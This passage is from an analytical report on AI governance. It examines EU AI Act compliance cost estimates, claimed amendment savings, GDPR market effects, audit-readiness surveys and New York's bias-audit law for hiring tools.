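Supervisors have since begun to fill that gap through inspections. Later in 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents. Its headings are familiar topics in AI governance: permitted use, risk classification, data governance, suppliers, testing and internal audit. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

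A list of questions for examiners may be almost as effective as a rule that a bank must satisfy before it switches a system on. A bank that expects an examiner to ask for its AI inventory will probably want one ready beforehand, and will send the CV seller another questionnaire to get the information for it.

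## What governance costs and whether it reduces harm

Answering one bank's questionnaire may take the CV seller a few days. It costs far more to build everything the questionnaire asks about. Published estimates for one high-risk system range from about €6,000 to €400,000, mostly because they leave out different costs.

### From €6,000 to €400,000 for one system

The lowest figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of its proposal for the AI Act. Officials assumed an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, estimated how long each new task would take, and multiplied the hours by an average wage. The maximum costs came out like this:

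| Task | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Provider |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Provider |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Provider, if it doesn't already follow standard practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | User |

The first three add up to €10,780. The Commission assumed firms would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system. An outside review would add €3,000 to €7,500, but the seller of the CV tool assesses its own product and doesn't need one. For the employer, the Commission expected human oversight to take about a tenth of one person's time and cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year. That is roughly four hours a week, enough to read 60 low-ranked CVs at four minutes each.

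The research behind these figures, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), assumed a wage of €32 an hour. The Brussels think tank CEPS carried out the study with two consultancies. Most of the experts at a workshop on the estimates thought the wage too low for AI specialists. At €32 an hour, the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 buys about 190 to 220 hours of work. At €80 an hour, the same work would cost €15,000 to €17,500.

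A bigger omission is the quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be "misleading". A twelve-person company that has only sold recruitment software probably has no such system, though a firm that makes heart monitors may.

The CEPS team did estimate this cost, mainly from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips. For a firm with 100 employees that launches one medical device, Cobbaert said that setting up the quality system would cost €80,000 to €160,000, and that the firm would also need an information security system, training, documents and several outside audits. (The study's summary table swaps the headings for firms with and without a quality system.) Cobbaert's case includes auditors that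 the CV seller doesn't have to hire, so the middle and right-hand columns below exclude their fees. The right-hand column also applies the study's rule that about half of most set-up costs are fixed and the rest rises with the number of staff.

| | 100 staff, outside audits | 100 staff, self-assessment | 12 staff, self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off costs, including one product | €193,000–330,050 | €124,900–224,900 | About €69,000–125,000 |
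| Yearly upkeep | €71,400 | €62,400 | €62,400 |

The upkeep estimate is based on one full-time employee at €32 an hour. A firm of twelve would more likely give the job to someone for a day or two a week, and the Act now lets small firms scale down their quality systems. Even so, the seller's first high-risk product will probably cost tens of thousands of euros, several times the Commission's figure. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of one expert's account of a different industry, which six of eleven respondents to a workshop survey considered the most realistic estimate.

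### How €31 billion got into the headlines

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to ITIF, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. That figure can be reconstructed from the Commission's numbers. The five items in the Commission's list add up to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. Applying 17% to the higher of the Commission's two forecasts of EU investment in AI, about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, gives €31 billion.

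CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which its study had assumed to be 10% of all AI systems, and that the 17% applies only to firms that do none of the required work already. Both objections are right, and the first alone cuts the total cost to about €3 billion.

CEPS was less fair about the Center's other claim, that a small business with one product could pay up to €400,000. It suggested that the Center had added a year's upkeep to the one-off costs. But CEPS's own study also adds the two, for a first-year total of €401,450.

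The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still had the larger number in its headline at least four years later. The article also cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, more than €200,000 of it for certification, which the law doesn't require for a CV tool. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, published in October, Mills (2026) gives a more recent figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills attributes it to the Commission but names no document, so it would be unwise to budget on it.

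### The savings claimed for the 2026 amendment

When the Commission proposed to amend the Act in November 2025, it claimed savings of €297 million to €433 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows the calculation, and several parts of it don't fit the law that the EU adopted the following July:

| Proposed change | Claimed saving a year | Difficulty |
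|---|---|---|
| Firms no longer have to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million | The adopted law softened the duty but kept one |
| High-risk rules wait for standards | €68–204 million | A delay saves money only while it lasts |
| The EU's AI Office takes over some supervision | €3.7 million | This helps authorities, not firms |
| Lighter rules for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | The stated assumptions give about 520 firms, not 1,250 |
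| No registration for exempt systems | €148,500 | The adopted law kept registration |

The literacy saving is more than half of the total. The Commission assumed that each of the 222,750 EU companies that use AI and have at least ten employees would save up to €1,000 a year. It acknowledged that many of them would train their staff anyway.

The saving from the delay depends on how much more compliance would cost without standards. In a survey of companies, 20% expected their costs to rise by over 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission's average rise of 34% is correct only if those companies expected no rise. The average among companies that gave a figure is about 57%. The survey shares are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so there may have been as few as 15 respondents.

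The officials then applied the 34% to their estimate of the total cost for all high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, before verification. The estimated saving therefore also relies on the €32 wage and leaves out quality systems. The Commission's larger claim of at least €5 billion by 2029 covers its whole digital package, including data and cybersecurity rules.

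### One product or fifty

Fixed costs favour firms with many products. At the low end of the CEPS figures, excluding outside audits, a firm spends €114,900 on systems that all its products share, €62,400 on a year's upkeep and €10,000 per product on documentation.

| First year | One product | Fifty products |
|---|---|---|
| Shared costs | €177,300 | €177,300 |
| Product documents | €10,000 | €500,000 |
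| Total | €187,300 | €677,300 |
| Cost per product | €187,300 | €13,546 |

If each product brings in €500,000 a year, governance costs the small firm 37% of its revenue and the large one under 3%. A firm with fifty products would need a more elaborate quality system, but even if its shared costs were five times as high, it would pay €27,730 per product, about a seventh of what the small firm pays.

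The European Commission argued in 2021 that large firms gain little from their size, because most of the extra costs arise again with every new system. That is correct on its own figures. If the only compliance cost is €7,000 per system, large and small firms pay the same for each one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to count the cost of the quality system, which should count because the Act requires one. The Commission also conceded that small firms find any cost harder to absorb. Businesses with fewer than ten employees produce an average of €69,000 a year in added value, and even €7,000 would be about a tenth of that.

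Several stakeholders told the CEPS team that some firms might stay out of regulated markets. In some cases the law intends this. The Commission gave the example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if its provider didn't have to stop it discriminating against women, and accepted that the market would lose such a product.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the closest precedent, and economists have studied its effects on competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 websites. One week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and services owned by Google and Facebook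 gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but concentration remained higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

App developers seem to have suffered more. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store to estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that the entry of new ones then fell by half. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that young technology firms in the EU raised less venture capital after the law than similar firms elsewhere.

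The AI Act may have smaller effects than these results suggest. The GDPR took effect on the same day for almost every business that handled personal data, while the AI Act puts heavy duties on a small share of AI systems. The harm to small app developers is also weak evidence of how the Act will affect companies that sell to large employers under negotiated contracts.

The AI Act could be worse for newcomers than the GDPR in one respect, because it exempts older designs, whereas the GDPR applied to old and new businesses alike. A start-up that launches a CV tool in 2028 will bear the full cost of compliance while competing with sellers of older tools who don't. Employers could also behave as the websites did. Having to collect evidence from every AI supplier gives them a reason to use fewer, and the ones they keep will tend to be large.

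The counterargument is that clear rules help small sellers win over cautious buyers. A personnel director knows the big software companies but has probably never heard of a firm of twelve people. If the small firm can show a declaration of conformity, which it could be fined for falsifying, the difference in reputation matters less. The Commission adds that small firms suffer more from legal uncertainty, because they have no legal department, and from differing national rules. It also cites a study of a regulatory sandbox where financial start-ups tested products under a regulator's supervision. Firms that entered raised an average of 15% more capital over the next two years, though some of the difference may be because the regulator picked promising firms.

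The argument is plausible, but nobody has estimated the extra sales. To cover upkeep of €62,400 a year, the CV seller would need four customers who would otherwise have bought from somebody else, if each brings in a profit of €20,000.

### Three-quarters expect to pass an audit

Many firms believe they already have what the law or their customers will ask for. In July 2026, Schellman published a survey of 525 US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI (O'Bannon, 2026, *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*). Of these, 74% believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 27% called their governance programme fully mature.

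A firm could pass an audit with a programme that its own staff consider unfinished, so O'Bannon's headline is wrong to treat the 27% as the share of firms that are ready. Other answers are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% had a formal AI governance policy and 44% had procedures for AI incidents, both of which an auditor would probably ask for early on. So at least 17% of respondents expected to pass without a policy, and at least 30% without incident procedures.

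Schellman describes the gap between confidence and maturity as the central finding of its *Enterprise Reality* (2026). The company sells AI audits and certification, so it gains if readers conclude that they need help. The published survey question also didn't tie "audit" to any particular law or standard, so respondents may have imagined quite different tests.

The share with a formal AI policy was lower in ISACA's 2026 poll, at 38%. ISACA sells training and certificates to auditors, so it also stands to gain from reporting a gap in governance. Schellman surveyed only people in the United States who already deal with AI, so the two results can't be compared directly. BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* reports that only 38% of ISACA's respondents were confident that their board understood AI risks. Neither survey checked organisations' actual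 practices, which could be better or worse than their written policies.

### Whether governed firms have fewer accidents

Comparing harm at firms with and without AI governance would give better evidence, but hardly any such comparisons exist. Schellman reports that 78% of organisations with mature governance run AI agents in production, compared with 22% of those still developing their programmes, and concludes that governance doesn't slow innovation. The reason for the difference is unclear. Large firms with big budgets can afford both agents and governance, and a firm that already runs agents has more reason to build up its controls. The comparison also measures AI use rather than how often the AI goes wrong.

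IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 comes closer to measuring harm. It covered 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, 13% of which reported breaches of AI models or applications. Of those, 97% lacked proper AI access controls. To show that such controls prevent breaches, the report would also need the figure for firms whose AI was not breached. If 95% of those firms also lacked the controls, the controls may have made little difference. IBM also sells security and governance software.

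There is firmer evidence from older fields. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the safety regulator had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no sign of lost jobs or sales. Because selection was random, this is good evidence that the inspections caused the declines. The study suggests that outside checks can reduce harm, though inspectors can't spot a biased ranking by sight, as they can an unguarded saw.

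Internal procedures have a more mixed record. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used such checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant drop in deaths at 101 of these hospitals, although almost all of them reported very high use. The first study had no separate control group, so it may have overstated the benefit. It's also likely that some Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt, just as a recruiter can open 60 CVs in four minutes without properly reviewing them.

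Making specific people responsible for a result seems to work better than training everyone to be careful. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, examined 708 US workplaces over three decades. Those that made particular people or committees responsible for diversity saw the broadest increases in the share of women and Black employees in management. Training to reduce managers' bias was least effective, although it worked better where somebody was responsible for results. The workplaces chose their own programmes, so employers' existing commitment to diversity may account for part of the effect. Still, the result favours having a named person sign off the CV tool over giving recruiters an hour of bias training.

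The AI Act will allow a proper comparison between CV tools launched shortly before 2 December 2027, which are exempt, and those launched shortly after. Sellers choose their launch dates, and the weaker ones may rush to beat the deadline, so researchers would have to test both groups of tools for bias themselves and allow for differences between the sellers. A large employer could run a simpler test by introducing its new checks in randomly chosen departments first and counting errors in all departments.

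### Eighteen audits from 391 New York employers

New York City's law on hiring tools shows that a rule can have little effect when employers decide for themselves whether it applies. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required bias audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

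The 373 employers for which no audit was found didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it uses a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule the others. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the output less weight than that, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. If 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, nearly all of that 5% had complied, but if half used them, only about 9% of that half had. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption.

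Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the four-fifths warning level. The tools may be that fair, or the public may be seeing mostly the good results. Employers with bad results have a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, because publishing those results could invite a lawsuit.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but most of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Few employers had posted a notice, so applicants would seldom have known enough to complain.

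The AI Act avoids part of this problem. It classifies a CV-ranking tool as high-risk no matter how much weight recruiters give it, and requires the seller to enter it in a public database, so outsiders can at least list the tools on sale. But private employers don't have to register that they use one, so researchers repeating the New York study in Paris or Warsaw in 2028 would again have to rely on employers' notices to applicants.

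### Documents in place of changes

Critics fear that governance will mostly produce documents. The research behind this criticism began with US civil rights law. Lauren Edelman argued in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) that when a law is vague and hard to enforce, employers respond with measures that look like compliance, such as an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure. Some of these help employees and others change very little. Edelman and colleagues (2011) found, in about a thousand US court opinions from 1965 to 1999, that judges increasingly accepted such measures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what obeying the law meant. Ari Waldman made a similar argument in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) about the assessments and compliance vendors' software that companies use to respond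 to privacy law.

The AI Act has the features that Edelman warned about. Its key terms, such as "sufficiently representative" and "acceptable", are vague, and the seller applies them to its own product. A seller could find a ratio of 0.70 for older applicants, write six pages explaining why that is acceptable, have someone sign them and ship the tool unchanged. Software that checks for missing documents would find nothing wrong.

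But those six pages would also prove that the seller knew about the gap, when it knew and who accepted it. Without them, an authority or a court would have to reconstruct the test years later, possibly after the seller had deleted the old version. Records also help testers inside the firm, because a report with a date and a number on it is harder to ignore than a concern raised in a meeting. However, some firms will avoid running tests whose results they wouldn't want an authority to read. The best remedy is to require minimum tests by law or by contract.

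Records lead to enforcement only if somebody reads them. In 2021 the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the Act. Its 2025 working document estimated, again from rough assumptions, that up to 7,425 companies have high-risk systems. If each file took one official two weeks, an authority with ten people working only on this could read about 220 a year. This is another reason to pick the files at random, as California's regulator did with workplaces.

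A firm can check whether its governance is symbolic without waiting for an authority to do so. Its board can ask how many systems the reviewers changed, delayed or refused in the past year, and request an example of each. If they reviewed 80 systems and all of them went out exactly as the developers had proposed, the firm's spending on governance has probably bought only documents.
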